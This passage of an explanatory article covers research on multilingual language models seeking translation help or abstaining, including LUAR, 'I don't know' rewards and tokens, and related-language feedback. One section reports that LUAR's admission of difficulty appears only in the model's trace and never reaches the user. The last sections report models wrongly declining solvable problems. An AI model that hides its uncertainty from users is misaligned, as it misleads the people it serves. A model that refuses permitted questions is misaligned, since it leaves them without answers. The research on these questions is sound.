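| Translation tool | 48.68% | 9.9% | 29.33% | 33.07% |
| Selective translation | 52.68% | 35.5% | 58.93% | 78.40% |
| LUAR | 54.39% | 20.3% | 56.27% | 87.20% |
| Everything translated | 55.39% | 100% | 78.40% | 88.53% |

Self-assessment barely helped on average, and it didn't help at all in the languages where help was most needed. The translation tool helped in Yoruba and Zulu, but the model still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Offering the tool can also lower accuracy. With it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 15.7% to 78.4% in Zulu but fell from 90.4% to 63.5% in Arabic, which the model could already read.

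LUAR was not trained on Yoruba or Zulu maths problems, so it must have applied what it learned from other languages. The gains may be larger than they would be on text written by people, because GPT-4.1 both translated these problems from English and translated them back during the test. On the human-reviewed questions in MMLU-ProX-Lite, LUAR raised accuracy from 41.0% to 65.2% in Zulu, but only from 42.3% to 46.7% in Yoruba, where translating every question would have raised it to 64.3%.

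LUAR is also not better than selective translation for every model. Qwen3-8B averages 54.3% across the four tests with LUAR and 55.2% with selective translation. But LUAR is cheaper to run. For Qwen3-4B, Kang and Kim estimate a cost per question of $0.00178 with LUAR, $0.00300 with selective translation and $0.00191 without any translation. LUAR costs less than answering without translation because its traces are shorter.

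In Yoruba and Zulu, LUAR called the translator much more often for problems that the original model could solve only with a translation than for those it could solve directly, which shows that LUAR learned more than a list of difficult languages. In other languages, it separated the two kinds of problem less well. In Swahili, it called the translator for 98.0% of the problems that needed a translation and 80.3% of those that the original model could solve directly. In Telugu, the figures were only 7.7% and 3.8%. In Bengali, it called the translator for none of the 13 problems that the original model could solve only with a translation.

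### Seeking help without telling the user

When Kang and Kim's model calls the translator, its trace opens with a scripted remark that "some parts are difficult for me to fully understand". This is close to the admission a user would want, but it appears only in the trace. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and properly formatted and whether the model called the translator, so a warning in the final answer does not increase it.

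LUAR therefore teaches a model to seek help, and users benefit only if its answers improve. A Yoruba speaker would still get about 44 wrong answers per 100 problems on PolyMath-Low, with no more warning than before. Kang and Kim suggest extending the method to abstention in future work.

Developers' software can detect the call, so it could also show the user the translation as the model's reading of the question. Someone who had asked about the kittens, and who also read English, could then check which number the model was about to triple. All of this requires a good translator. In Bansal and colleagues' test, commercial systems often mistranslated Dinka badly, so a model that sought help with a Dinka message might only replace its own misreading with another, and would do better to decline.

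### Rewards and tokens for "I don't know"

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a simple way to train a model to decline. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, as the paper suggests for homework help, the threshold is 50%. If λ is 100, its suggestion for medical diagnosis, the threshold is about 99%. Setting λ to zero gives the usual training, in which a wrong guess loses nothing. The scoring rule is the same as OpenAI's proposal for tests, with λ in place of t/(1 − t).

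An earlier method works at the level of single tokens and needs no questions with marked answers. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token meaning "I don't know" to a model's vocabulary and continued its pre-training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's likeliest next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the new one:

Share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / highest probability of any token)

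Suppose a model has to complete "Paris is the capital of" and gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.2. The training moves ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.6), or one third, of the target from "France" to "I don't know", leaving two thirds on "France". If "France" is already the most likely token, nothing moves, and the training penalises any probability the model gives to "I don't know".

The training reduced Mistral 7B's wrong answers on both question sets, but on the harder set it also reduced right answers. On TriviaQA, the original model got 52 out of 100 questions right and 48 wrong. After the training, it still got 52 right, gave about 20 wrong answers and declined the rest. On PopQA, which contains harder factual questions, wrong answers fell from about 65 to 6 per 100 and right answers from about 36 to 21. Comparing several sampled answers and declining when they disagreed did nearly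 as well on TriviaQA without extra training, so much of the benefit comes from letting the model decline at all.

The method worked less well with the two smallest models, which used the new token so often that they gave few right answers. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, Cohen and Dobler planned to treat detected uncertainty as a cue to use more computing time or consult other sources. LUAR later did something similar with translation.

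### Second opinions in related languages

Training methods developed in English don't necessarily work in other languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for deciding when to abstain did much worse in low-resource languages. One method asked the model for a confidence score, and in low-resource languages Aya-13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

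In their alternative, the model answers the question, writes a paragraph of feedback on its answer in each of three related languages, and then uses the feedback to judge whether the answer is true. If it judges the answer false, it abstains. The researchers chose the languages by averaging six measures of similarity, including grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography.

The score for this task is the share of questions on which the model answers when its answer is right or abstains when its answer is wrong. On exam questions in seven South Asian languages, GPT-4 scored 67.8% with feedback in related languages, 63.1% with feedback in random languages, 61.7% with feedback in English and 61.3% with feedback in the question's own language. Across the models and tests, feedback in related languages beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.2%. But choosing at random would score 50%, and GPT-4 reached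 only 59.2% on common-sense questions even with feedback in related languages.

The method may be better at exposing gaps in knowledge than at exposing misreadings, because only the feedback is in another language and the question stays in the original. A model that misreads a Telugu question when answering could misread it in the same way when commenting on its answer in Kannada.

Later work also used several languages. *CausalAbstain* (2025) chose related languages in the same way and added causal reasoning to the decision to abstain. *MKA* (2025) checks whether a model's answers in different languages agree. Comparing answers could reveal a misreading if the model understood the question in one language but not in another, but agreement would be misleading if every version contained the same mistranslation.

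### What it costs to abstain too often

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On PopQA, Mistral 7B gave about 15 fewer right answers and 59 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions when it had an "I don't know" token. Abstaining at that rate is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong medicine dose probably does that much harm, but it is less clear that a wrong suggestion does if the user can check it at a glance.

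Models can also wrongly refuse more questions in some languages than in others. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested French-Alpaca-8B, which was adapted to French, and Llama-Krikri-8B, which was adapted to Greek. When the prompt allowed the models to call a problem unsolvable, each did so most often in the language it was adapted to. They caught more unsolvable problems in that language but also rejected more solvable ones. Extra training in a language may therefore make a model refuse more questions in that language without making it better at telling which ones it should refuse.

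Even perfect abstention would leave many people without answers. If Qwen3-4B declined exactly the Zulu maths problems it would otherwise get wrong, it would decline 92 out of 100. With LUAR's translations it would decline only 13, so a developer would do better to have the model get a translation first and decline only if it is still uncertain.
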